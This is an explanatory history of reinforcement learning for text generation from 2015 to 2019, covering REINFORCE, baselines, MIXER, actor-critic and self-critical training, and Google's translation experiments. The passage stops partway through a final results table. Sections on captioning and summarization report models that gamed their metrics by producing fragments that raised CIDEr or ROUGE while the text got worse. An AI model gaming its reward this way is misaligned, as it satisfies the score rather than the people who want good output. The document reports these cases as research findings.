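# Why reinforcement learning for language models was neglected until about 2019

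## Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes text by choosing one token at a time. Developers first train the model to predict human writing. They now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something, a person or a program scores it with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The rewards came first from human preferences and later also from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, calls reinforcement learning "a central paradigm" for aligning large language models.

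Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for training text generators with reinforcement learning, and proved that its average update raises the expected reward. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted it to neural networks that wrote headlines, translations and image captions. Yet the method became a standard part of training language models only after 2019.

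"Neglected" could mean that few people studied reinforcement learning for language models, that researchers studied it but the builders of deployed systems did not adopt it, or that the builders tried it, disliked the results and abandoned it. A shortage of studies would point to ignorance or fashion, whereas abandonment would suggest a problem with the method itself, at least as it then existed.

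Reinforcement learning for text generation was already an active research topic before 2019. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2017), a general overview of the field, had separate sections on dialogue, machine translation and text generation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed reinforcement learning for networks that turn one sequence into another, and was accompanied by a software library for trying the methods on summarisation. The claim to test is therefore that these methods were studied but not adopted. Particular teams may still have tried and abandoned them, but each case needs evidence that the team trained a system this way and then decided against it.

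### Learning to predict the next token

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". The model reads "the cat sat on the" and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that "mat" gets a larger share. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, the quantity to minimise is

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

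where the sum runs over all positions t. Minimising L is the same as maximising the probability of the whole text, hence the name maximum-likelihood training.

At each position, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and then converts these scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability 0.02, training raises its logit in proportion to 0.98 and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Every position in every sentence supplies a correction like this, and nobody has to judge the network's output because the human text already contains the right tokens.

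Ranzato and colleagues criticized this procedure for two reasons. First, the model always continues a human-written prefix during training, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. They called this mismatch exposure bias. Second, the loss measures how well the model predicts one word at a time, while researchers judged the finished text, usually with an automatic score.

The usual scores were BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both count short word sequences that the output shares with a human reference. BLEU measures the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short. ROUGE-2 measures the share of the reference's two-word sequences that occur in the output.

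Take "the cat sat on the mat" as the reference and "the dog sat on the mat" as the output. Five of the output's six words match, as do three of its five pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three four-word runs. BLEU is therefore the fourth root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3, or about 0.54, and ROUGE-2 is 3/5. Now try "a cat was sitting on the mat", which has the right animal. ROUGE-2 drops to 2/5, and BLEU drops to zero because no run of four words matches. (Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, so published scores rarely hit zero like this. A reward for one sentence has no such cushion.)

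Neither score has a useful gradient for ordinary training to follow. A slight change to a parameter usually leaves the model's top choices the same, so the BLEU score of its output doesn't move. With a slightly larger change, one word changes and the score jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the reward, not its derivative.

### Prefixes, tokens and a reward at the end

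In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state picks an action, moves to a new state and eventually receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In text generation, the state is the text written so far, together with any input, such as a sentence to translate. The action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. The policy is the language model, which receives a single reward when the text is complete.

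This formulation has hardly changed. Ranzato and colleagues described the network as an agent, its parameters as defining a policy and each predicted word as an action, with BLEU or ROUGE-2 as the reward at the end of the sequence. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action as the next token. The main difference is the reward, which now comes from checking an answer. Researchers already had this formulation before 2019, so the neglect of the method must have had other causes.

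Researchers also had an algorithm for this problem. Williams had described episodic REINFORCE, for networks that act for several steps and get one reward at the end. But he reported that REINFORCE was "generally very slow even when it succeeds", and that the episodic version was slower still because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps. For example, if a translation has one bad word and nineteen good ones, all twenty words get the same reward.

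### The REINFORCE gradient

Write y for a complete text, p(y) for the probability that the model produces it, and r(y) for its reward. The aim is to maximise the average reward,

J = Σ p(y) r(y)

with the sum running over all possible texts. Let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The reward of a given text does not depend on the parameters, so only p(y) changes:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

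Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts. But ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and this turns the sum into an average over texts that the model itself produces:

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log p(y) ]

The "log-derivative trick" rewrites the gradient of the expected reward as an average, which can be estimated by sampling. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's basic analytical tools.

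The model writes a text and receives a score for it. The update that would make that text more likely is then multiplied by the score. Since log p(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual tokens, the unscaled update is the one from next-token training, with the model's own text in place of the human one. As Ranzato and colleagues pointed out, the word the model chose stands in for the correct answer, and the reward determines how strongly the update pushes towards it.

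If all rewards are positive, however, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every output the model samples. Suppose two translations score 30 and 32. Both are pushed up, the better one slightly more, so the useful information is the small difference between two large updates. Subtracting a baseline b of 31 leaves rewards of −1 and +1, which makes the worse translation less likely and the better one more likely.

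The subtraction does not bias the result. The term it adds to the average is, apart from its sign,

E[ b ∇log p(y) ] = b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y) = b ∇(Σ p(y)) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all texts always add up to 1, whatever the parameters. The proof needs b to be independent of the particular text sampled, a condition that Williams stated in the definition of the algorithm. Ranzato and colleagues met it by fitting a linear regression that predicted the reward from the network's internal state before each word. Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, use a method now common for language models: sample several answers to the same prompt, and subtract from each reward the average reward of the others.

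A baseline can change the variance of the gradient, meaning how much the estimated update differs from one random sample to the next. Williams considered a single unit with two possible outputs, both earning a positive reward. Without a baseline, the unit's probabilities move randomly, though on average towards the better output, and it sometimes settles permanently on the worse one. With any baseline between the two rewards, every step moves towards the better output. Williams also admitted that his theory gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another. The preference came from experiments.

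### How large the search is

Reinforcement learning doesn't help if the model never writes anything good. Ranzato and colleagues put the typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and the typical sentence at 10 to 30 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a sentence length of 20, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible sequences, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even if 10¹⁸ different sentences were acceptable translations of some source sentence, a network with random parameters, choosing roughly evenly among all words, would produce one of them with a probability of about 10⁻⁶².

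Maximum-likelihood training shrinks this search enormously, and perplexity gives a rough measure of how much. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, and can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. A model that assigns equal probability to 10,000 words has a perplexity of 10,000. Ranzato and colleagues gave about that figure for a random network, and 50 for a good trained model on one of their datasets. Fifty choices at each of 20 positions make 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, sequences.

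That is still far too many to try. It is also only an effective number, since a trained model does not give 50 words equal probability and the rest none. But it is 10⁴⁶ times smaller than 10⁸⁰, and imitation achieves that reduction before any reward is used. This is consistent with the experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, who could never get plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. Their own method, MIXER, therefore began from a network they had already trained by maximum likelihood.

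### What a rare success costs

A small example shows how a large search space makes the gradient estimate noisy. Suppose the model chooses between two options, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and picks the rewarded option with probability p. The goal is to estimate the gradient on that option's logit.

When the model picks the successful option, the derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p, the reward is 1, and the estimate is 1 − p. When it picks the other, the reward is 0 and so is the estimate. The average over many samples is p(1 − p). The variance is p(1 − p)³, so the standard deviation is (1 − p)√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample:

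√(p / (1 − p))

Averaging over N independent samples multiplies this ratio by √N, so the signal equals the noise at about (1 − p)/p samples. The estimate is still noisy at that point, and a ratio of 3 would take nine times as many samples. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the average reward, p, as the baseline.

| Success probability p | Average gradient | Samples, no baseline | Samples, baseline p |
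|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 | 97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The baseline reduces the number of samples needed by nearly half when p = 0.2, but by almost nothing when p is one in a million. In principle, a baseline of 1 − p would remove all the noise from this one logit, but setting it would require knowing in advance which option succeeds, which is what the search is meant to find out.

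Later work on large language models finds the same pattern in more realistic settings. *VICO* (2026), on models that reason about images, derives a learning signal proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that when a model answers one prompt N times, the signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as a squared quantity, stays below 4Np(1 − p) if p is under a quarter or over three quarters. At p = 0.000001, even a ratio of 1 therefore requires more than 250,000 answers to a single prompt. This bound is looser than the figure in the table but implies the same order of effort.

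Maximum-likelihood training gives much larger updates than reinforcement learning when success is rare, because it follows the gradient of log p, which is the gradient of p divided by p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two for tasks with right and wrong answers. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts, the maximum-likelihood gradient would be a million times larger. In the two-option example it is 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when p is small and the REINFORCE gradient is almost zero. Anyone who had a good human answer to copy in 2015 thus had a strong reason to copy it. The same paper describes reinforcement learning as a "workaround" for cases where one cannot differentiate through the sampling, and proposes dividing the summed updates by the number of successful samples instead of the number of all samples. This restores much of the missing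 weight on hard problems, although a batch without any successes still produces no update.

Batches with no successes are common when p is small. If p is one in a million, a million samples have about a 37% chance of containing no success. Researchers usually treat this as a separate problem called exploration. The model has to sample outputs it currently gives low probability, or training cannot reinforce the better ones. In this example, though, high variance and the difficulty of exploration both result from a small p. More samples help with both, but the number needed grows as 1/p. Starting from a better model also helps with both, and may take far less compute.

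The example is harsher in one respect than the experiments of 2015, because BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit and the algorithm can learn something even from a mediocre translation. With those metrics, p is better read as the chance of sampling a text noticeably better than the model's usual output. The arithmetic applies more directly to right-or-wrong rewards, and there the starting model has changed a great deal. *Reinforce-Ada* reports a base model that, on average, answered 26.5% of a set of prompts correctly on a single attempt. At that success rate, the formula gives about three samples. On nearly a fifth of the prompts, however, the same model failed all 256 attempts.

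## The first neural experiments with sequence-level rewards, 2015 to 2017

Researchers were training systems on their own output before neural text generators existed. In *Search-based Structured Prediction*, Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) presented SEARN, an algorithm which builds an answer one decision at a time. It was designed for tasks whose answer has many interdependent parts, such as labelling every word of a sentence or writing a summary. Daumé and colleagues borrowed the word "policy" for their decision rule from reinforcement learning, and described their field as reinforcement learning in a "degenerate world" where the system sees everything at the first step.

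SEARN starts from a policy that can look up the right answers in the training data. In each round it runs the current policy on the training examples. At every step it tries each possible decision, lets the policy finish the answer, and records how much worse the result is than with the best decision. It then trains a new classifier on these differences and adds it to the policy. The rounds repeat until the look-up part has almost no influence and can be removed. Daumé and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the training score for summaries six years before Ranzato and colleagues. On 250-word summaries, their system scored 8.24 out of 100. The best entry in a 2005 competition scored 7.25, or about 7.89 after a rough correction for its older training data.

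They also cited a theorem by Matti Kääriäinen on what can go wrong without such training. Suppose a classifier gives yes-or-no labels to a sequence of length T, and makes errors at a rate ε when it sees the correct previous label. In the worst case, the expected number of wrong labels when it has to use its own previous label is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

This happens if one error flips every later label until a second error flips them back. With an error rate of 1% and 100 labels, the formula gives about 29 wrong labels instead of 1.

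### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Exposure bias is the same problem in text generation. A network trained on the sentence "I took a long walk" might write "I took a walk" and then have to continue from there. If it has only learned to continue sentences written by humans, one mistake may lead to more.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed a simple remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Before each token, the training program chooses at random whether the network reads the true previous token or one the network generated itself. The program nearly always chooses the true token at first, then chooses the network's own more often as training proceeds. The team tested this on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.6 (published scores are usually out of 100), and the method helped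 the team win the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Feeding in random words instead of the network's own gave 29.2, so noise alone accounted for some of the gain. A network that read only its own tokens from the beginning of training scored 11.2.

Scheduled sampling uses no reward. The target is always the next token of the human text, whatever the network has just read. Ranzato and colleagues showed the flaw in this with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the network has produced "I took a walk", the target is still the fifth word of the human sentence, "walk", so training pushes the network towards "I took a walk walk". Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the method is also statistically inconsistent, meaning it can settle on the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data.

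SEARN avoids the misaligned targets by finding the best next decision after any prefix, even one that contains mistakes. This is usually intractable for text generation, whereas training with a reward requires only a score for the finished text.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook named their method MIXER, for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. (Cross-entropy is another name for the maximum-likelihood loss.) They first trained the network by maximum likelihood for 20 or 25 passes through the data. For the next five passes, they kept using maximum likelihood on all but the last two or three words of the human text. The network generated the remaining words itself, and they used REINFORCE to train it on the BLEU or ROUGE-2 score of the result. Every five passes, they started REINFORCE another two or three words earlier, until it covered the whole sentence.

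This schedule keeps the search small at first. At a perplexity of 50, two free words allow about 2,500 effective continuations, compared with about 10³⁴ for a 20-word sentence.

MIXER's baseline was a linear regression trained to minimise the squared error of its reward predictions. The researchers blocked that error from changing the network itself, to prevent a feedback loop. Because they sampled only one text per input, training relied heavily on these predictions, and they named poor estimates as a cause of slow convergence.

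All three test systems were recurrent networks, which read words one at a time and keep a running summary in a vector of fixed length. The table gives that length as the number of units. The scores are ROUGE-2 for headlines and BLEU for the other two tasks. All scores are for greedy decoding, in which the network picks its most probable word at every step.

| Task | Training data | Units | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
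|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 179,414 article openings with headlines | 128 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | about 153,000 sentence pairs | 256 | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | about 80,000 images | 512 | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on each task, but in translation, scheduled sampling achieved 2.38 of MIXER's 2.99-point gain without any reward. On headlines, scheduled sampling lowered the score, and only training on the reward raised it. That improvement was specific to the score used in training. The headline network trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU score of 5.80, below the 8.16 of the network trained by maximum likelihood alone, while the network trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

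Later researchers disagreed about how much harm exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that it lowers quality somewhat, but that the loss is limited and does not grow with the length of the prefix, apparently because language models can recover from their own mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) analysed text generation as a form of imitation learning and found that errors accumulate. Exposure bias was one of the two standard arguments for reinforcement learning in this period. The other was the mismatch between training loss and test score, and Keneshloo and colleagues built their survey around both. If exposure bias is mild, the case for reinforcement learning depends mainly on the mismatch, and that argument is weak where the test score is a poor measure of quality.

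### A critic that reads the reference

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, tried to reduce the noise in the gradient. REINFORCE learns only about the words it happened to sample. They added a second network, the critic, which estimates a value Q(a) for every possible next word a. This value is the score the text can still expect to gain if the generator, or actor, writes a and then carries on as usual. The gradient estimate becomes

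∇J ≈ Σₜ Σₐ ∇p(a | text so far) Q(a)

with one sum over positions and the other over the whole vocabulary. At every position, words with high values become more likely and words with low values less likely, including words the actor did not choose. This estimate has lower variance than that of REINFORCE, but it is biased wherever the critic is wrong.

The critic also receives the reference translation as input, which is legitimate because the critic isn't used after training. In one example, the reference was "and there's one I want to talk about", and the actor produced "one of them i want to tell you about here". At the step where the actor produced "tell", the critic gave "talk" the highest value of any word.

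Bahdanau and colleagues trained the critic with temporal-difference learning, in which the value of a word should equal its immediate reward plus the average value of the next word, weighted by the actor's probabilities. They scored every partial translation and used the change in score as the reward for the latest word. This gave the critic feedback at every step without changing the best policy, because the changes add up to the final score.

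Training two networks on each other's output was fragile. The standard set-up reached 23.16 BLEU on validation data within ten passes. The best score was 8.14 without a slowly updated copy of the critic to supply its training targets, and 20.55 without a penalty that stopped the critic from giving extreme values to rare words.

On the German–English task, actor-critic training raised greedy BLEU from 19.33 to 21.66. On a larger English–French dataset of over 12 million sentence pairs, the team mixed in some likelihood training, and the greedy score rose from 29.33 to 30.85. But translation systems of the time normally used beam search, which keeps several partial translations as it goes and returns the most probable finished one. On the English–French data, beam search alone improved the likelihood-trained model by 1.38 points, almost as much as the 1.52 from actor-critic training, and the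 two together improved it by 1.80. On the German–English data, REINFORCE with a linear baseline scored 1.59 points above maximum likelihood with greedy decoding but 0.11 below it with beam search. A translation team that already used beam search therefore had much less to gain from these methods than one that used greedy decoding.

Bahdanau and colleagues were also surprised to find that a hybrid beat their main method on the small dataset, scoring 22.24 with greedy decoding. The hybrid used REINFORCE, with the critic only as a baseline. They suspected that training on sampled text reduces overfitting, much as more varied data would, in which case the noisier gradient may have helped. Part of the gain would then be due to the small number of examples. On the large dataset, the hybrid scored lower than the main method, and with beam search it scored slightly lower than maximum likelihood.

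Their best evidence that overfitting was not the whole explanation came from an artificial task, in which the network had to restore text after a program had randomly replaced some characters. The team had a practically unlimited supply of examples and never used one twice. Actor-critic training still lowered the error rate in all four versions of the task, including from 40.87% to 37.0% in the hardest.

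### The model's own best guess as a baseline

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to learn a baseline. For each image, the network produces one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding. The baseline is the greedy caption's score, so a sampled caption becomes more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy one. Since the greedy caption does not depend on the sample, the gradient stays unbiased. The only extra computation is generating and scoring the greedy caption.

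The reward was CIDEr, a caption score that compares word sequences with several human captions and gives rare sequences more weight. One set of experiments used the same basic captioning model throughout, with greedy decoding:

| Training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 90.9 |
| MIXER without a baseline | 101.9 |
| MIXER with its learned baseline | 104.9 |
| Self-critical training | 106.3 |

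Starting from a trained network, REINFORCE without any baseline provided 11 of the 15.4 points, and better baselines added the rest. The order was the same for a stronger model, which averaged 110.4 over four runs with plain REINFORCE, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical one. Noise was therefore manageable here. The gains also remained under beam search, which raised the likelihood-trained model's score only to 94.0. On the official MSCOCO test server, a combination of four self-critical models scored 114.7, against a previous best of 104.9.

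In early runs, most of the gains came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", although CIDEr has safeguards against this kind of gaming. The team solved the problem by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, so that an unfinished caption lost points. The results also depended on which score was used as the reward. Training on CIDEr improved all four of the usual caption scores, while training on METEOR, another word-matching score, improved METEOR but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5.

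Self-critical training became popular among captioning researchers. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, got better results with a different baseline and no extra computation. *CoRoVA* (2025) still uses the original version, applying it to code completion as an alternative to newer algorithms that need more computation. The idea also reappeared in training large language models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReMax, which learns from human preferences and uses the reward of the greedy response as its baseline. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) contrasts this approach with GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which uses the average reward of several samples. A good baseline that needed little computation was thus available by the end of 2016, so the lack of one can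 explain little of the delay after that.

### What the starting model had to provide

Ranzato and colleagues considered both the likelihood-trained start and the gradual schedule essential to MIXER. They reported that training failed with plain REINFORCE from a random start, and also when they mixed in the likelihood loss without the schedule. But these failures don't show whether a network that can already produce coherent text needs the schedule.

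Two later experiments suggest that REINFORCE does not need MIXER's schedule. Bahdanau and colleagues ran REINFORCE with a linear baseline on a trained translation model, without the schedule. They reached 20.92 BLEU, about the same as MIXER's 20.73, although their model started 1.6 points higher. Rennie and colleagues dropped the schedule for image captioning and found that training was faster, with equal or better results.

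Nobody managed to do without pretraining. Bahdanau and colleagues explained why both the actor and the critic in their method needed it. An untrained actor writes random text that earns almost no reward, so the critic has nothing to learn from, and an untrained critic gives the actor a useless training signal. They therefore trained the actor by maximum likelihood first, then the critic on the actor's output, and then both together. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018), a follow-up with a modified actor-critic method, needed the same order and continued some likelihood training to prevent divergence.

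By 2017 this procedure was routine. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), Edunov, Ott, Ranzato and colleagues trained their German–English translation models by maximum likelihood for at least 200 passes through the data, then on whole-sentence losses for only 10 to 20. One such loss was expected risk, which is related to REINFORCE and compares several candidate translations of each sentence, usually 16. On an English–French dataset of 35.5 million sentence pairs, sequence-level training reached 41.5 BLEU, matching the best systems of the time.

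A model already trained on likelihood could also be too confident to explore. Rennie and colleagues cut short the likelihood training of some captioning models so that they would explore more early in reinforcement learning. Bahdanau and colleagues saw their actor become almost deterministic during training, at which point the gradient vanished, and concluded that the problem needed more work. The starting model had to be good enough to earn rewards while remaining uncertain enough to try new outputs. In 2015 and 2016 it was also a small network that learned language entirely from the task's own examples. The headline-writing model had 179,414 of them.

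## Google's translation system of 2016 and the limits of automatic scores

In 2016 a team at Google tried reinforcement learning on a translation system it was building for production, then left it out of the tests on production data. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) published the automatic scores and human ratings behind the decision in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*.

Google's network had eight layers of recurrent units to read the source sentence and eight more to write the translation, with 1,024 units per layer. It learned from 36 million English–French or 5 million English–German sentence pairs. The team first trained it by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving. This method trains only on correct translations, so the model never learns to rank a nearly right translation above a terrible one. The team added a reinforcement learning stage to teach it that ranking.

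### A reward for single sentences

Because BLEU can drop to zero on a single sentence, Wu and colleagues replaced it with a score they called GLEU, which pools all runs of one to four tokens. Precision is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output. GLEU is the smaller of the two.

With the earlier reference, "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the dog sat on the mat" matches 11 of 18 runs, for a GLEU of 0.61. "A cat was sitting on the mat", which had a BLEU of zero, shares 7 runs with the reference. The output has 22 runs and the reference has 18, so its GLEU is the smaller ratio, 7/22, or 0.32. Using the smaller ratio also prevents the model from gaining by writing very little, since the one-word output "the" has perfect precision but a recall of 1/18. Over a whole test set, the team found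 that GLEU correlated quite well with BLEU.

For the baseline, the team sampled 15 translations of each source sentence and used their mean reward, much as GRPO later did. To keep training stable, the team maximised a mixed objective:

0.017 × (log-probability of the human translation) + (expected GLEU)

The first term has a meaningful effect despite its weight of 0.017. If a sampled translation scores 0.1 above the baseline, its update has a weight of 0.1, only about six times that of the human translation. Updates from different samples also partly cancel out, while those from the human translation always raise the probability of that same translation.

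### Higher BLEU, flat human ratings

Ordinary training on the English–French data took about six days on 96 GPUs. Refinement with reinforcement learning ran for 400,000 steps, which took about three more days. The table gives the results for single models, averaged over eight runs, and for ensembles of eight models.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model, BLEU | 38.95 | 39.92 |
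| English–French, ensemble, BLEU | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, single model, BLEU | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–German, ensemble, BLEU | 26.20 | 26.30 |
| English–French, ensemble, human rating (0 to 6) | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The single German models gained about 0.4 points on the development set, which the team used to decide when to stop training, but nothing on the test set. This may be because the team turned off dropout, which reduces overfitting, during the reinforcement learning stage. Doing so would matter more for German, which had far less data.

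Human raters fluent in both languages scored four French translations of each of 500 sentences, on a scale from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation). An older phrase-based system, which translated by piecing together stored phrases, averaged 3.87, and the human reference translations averaged 4.82. The averages for the two neural ensembles were between these scores and differed by 0.02 points.

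Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the flat ratings. The sample was small, the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. They did not determine which was right. The result left it unclear whether reinforcement learning improved translations or only their BLEU scores, so they did not use it in the experiments on production data. In those experiments, models trained only by maximum likelihood closed between 58% and 87% of the gap in ratings between Google's phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the languages. Because these gains were already large, the team had little reason to add another training stage of doubtful value.

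### What 500 sentences can detect

BLEU rose by 3.35 points between the phrase-based system and the first neural ensemble, while the human rating rose by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should add about 0.14 to the rating.

The chance of detecting a gain of 0.14 with 500 sentences depends on how much the difference between two systems' ratings varies from sentence to sentence. If the standard deviation of that difference is 1 point, the standard error of the average is 1/√500, or 0.045, and a standard significance test would detect the gain about 89% of the time. The chance falls to 57% if the standard deviation is 1.5 points and to 36% if it is 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval around the observed change of −0.02 runs from about −0.20 to +0.16, which includes the expected gain.

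The true figure may also be below 0.14. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) cites evidence that BLEU underestimates translation systems that are not phrase-based. If so, part of the 0.59-point rise reflects a bias in BLEU, and a BLEU point is worth less than 0.18. The test was therefore large enough to rule out a big improvement from reinforcement learning, but probably not a small one.

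Human evaluations in the field were often too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that the most common design for human rating studies was too weak to detect small differences between models. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) estimated that half of past translation comparisons would have needed at least twice as many samples to reach significance reliably.

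Systems of all kinds also commonly showed small BLEU gains without a visible gain in human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, compared BLEU with human ratings for every pair of systems in a 2019 translation competition. They concluded that a difference of 1 to 2 BLEU points corresponds to a real improvement, as judged by people, only about half the time, though some of those human comparisons may have missed real differences. BLEU did much better on pairs whose human ratings differed significantly. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2021) found that BLEU ranked 87% of 885 such pairs from the same competition correctly. Google's flat ratings are therefore weak evidence that its model had learned to exploit the score, because raters might also have missed a gain of 0.81 BLEU achieved in many other ways.

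### A cheaper route to part of the gain

Google's system used beam search, which tends to favour short translations because each additional token lowers the total log-probability. Wu and colleagues corrected for this by ranking a candidate translation Y of a source sentence X by

log p(Y | X) / ((5 + |Y|)/6)^α + β Σᵢ log min(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ, 1)

The first term is length normalization, which divides the log-probability by a quantity that grows with the number of tokens in the translation, |Y|. The second is a coverage penalty. The number aᵢⱼ measures how heavily the network relied on source token i when it produced output token j. If these numbers add up to less than 1 for some source token, the translation has probably skipped part of the sentence, and the penalty lowers its score. The constants α and β set the strength of the two corrections.

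Neither correction requires any training. On the English–French development set, they had the following effect on BLEU:

| Decoding | Maximum likelihood | With reinforcement learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only (α = β = 0) | 30.3 | 32.0 | 1.7 |
| Both corrections (α = β = 0.2) | 31.4 | 32.2 | 0.8 |

Better decoding thus cut the advantage of reinforcement learning by about half. Wu and colleagues attributed the overlap to GLEU, which already penalises translations that leave something out or add too much, so the refined model had learned to avoid both. They tried 36 combinations of α and β. One pass over the development set took 22 minutes on one machine's processors, so the whole search would take about 13 hours there, compared with three days for the reinforcement learning stage. Bahdanau and colleagues had seen a similar overlap between beam search and their actor-critic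 method.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

A summarization experiment at Salesforce produced a much larger gap between automatic scores and human judgement. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. From the likelihood-trained model, they produced one version using self-critical training alone and another using a mixed objective, which gave the reinforcement learning loss a weight of 0.9984 and the likelihood loss a weight of 0.0016. The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the summary and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

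For 100 articles, five raters then scored each summary without knowing which model had written it. They gave scores from 1 to 10 for readability, meaning how well written the summary was, and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. ROUGE-1, also in the table, counts the single words a summary shares with the reference summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
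|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest scores but the worst summaries. One summary of a motor-racing report begins with two good sentences and then breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. Fragments like these can raise ROUGE-L because they add words that also occur in the reference, and the score does not depend on whether the sentences are complete. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward, since it led to summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

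The drop of 2.58 points in readability is far too large to attribute to a small sample. The mixed model's lead of 0.28 over maximum likelihood is less certain. In a blog post about the work, Paulus, Xiong and Socher suggested that replacing ROUGE as the reward with a score closer to human judgement might improve the summaries further.

### Was the reward at fault?

These two studies only partly support the conclusion that reinforcement learning worked and the reward was bad. The summarization result supports it, because the algorithm raised the score it was given while quality fell, so failed optimisation cannot be the explanation. Google's French result is compatible with the same account, but it could also be a real improvement too small for the test to detect. The German result doesn't fit, because the single models' BLEU score did not rise on the test set.

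The success of the mixed objective also does not show whether the reward or the algorithm was at fault. The likelihood term may have made up for a reward that ignores fluency, or it may have kept a noisy training process from drifting. A cleaner test would change the reward and keep the algorithm the same.

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, ran such a test with a much stronger starting model, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO throughout and changed only the reward. One option was BLEU and another was COMETKiwi, a network trained on human judgements of translations. XCOMET, a similar network, served as a separate check. The results for Chinese to English were:

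| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
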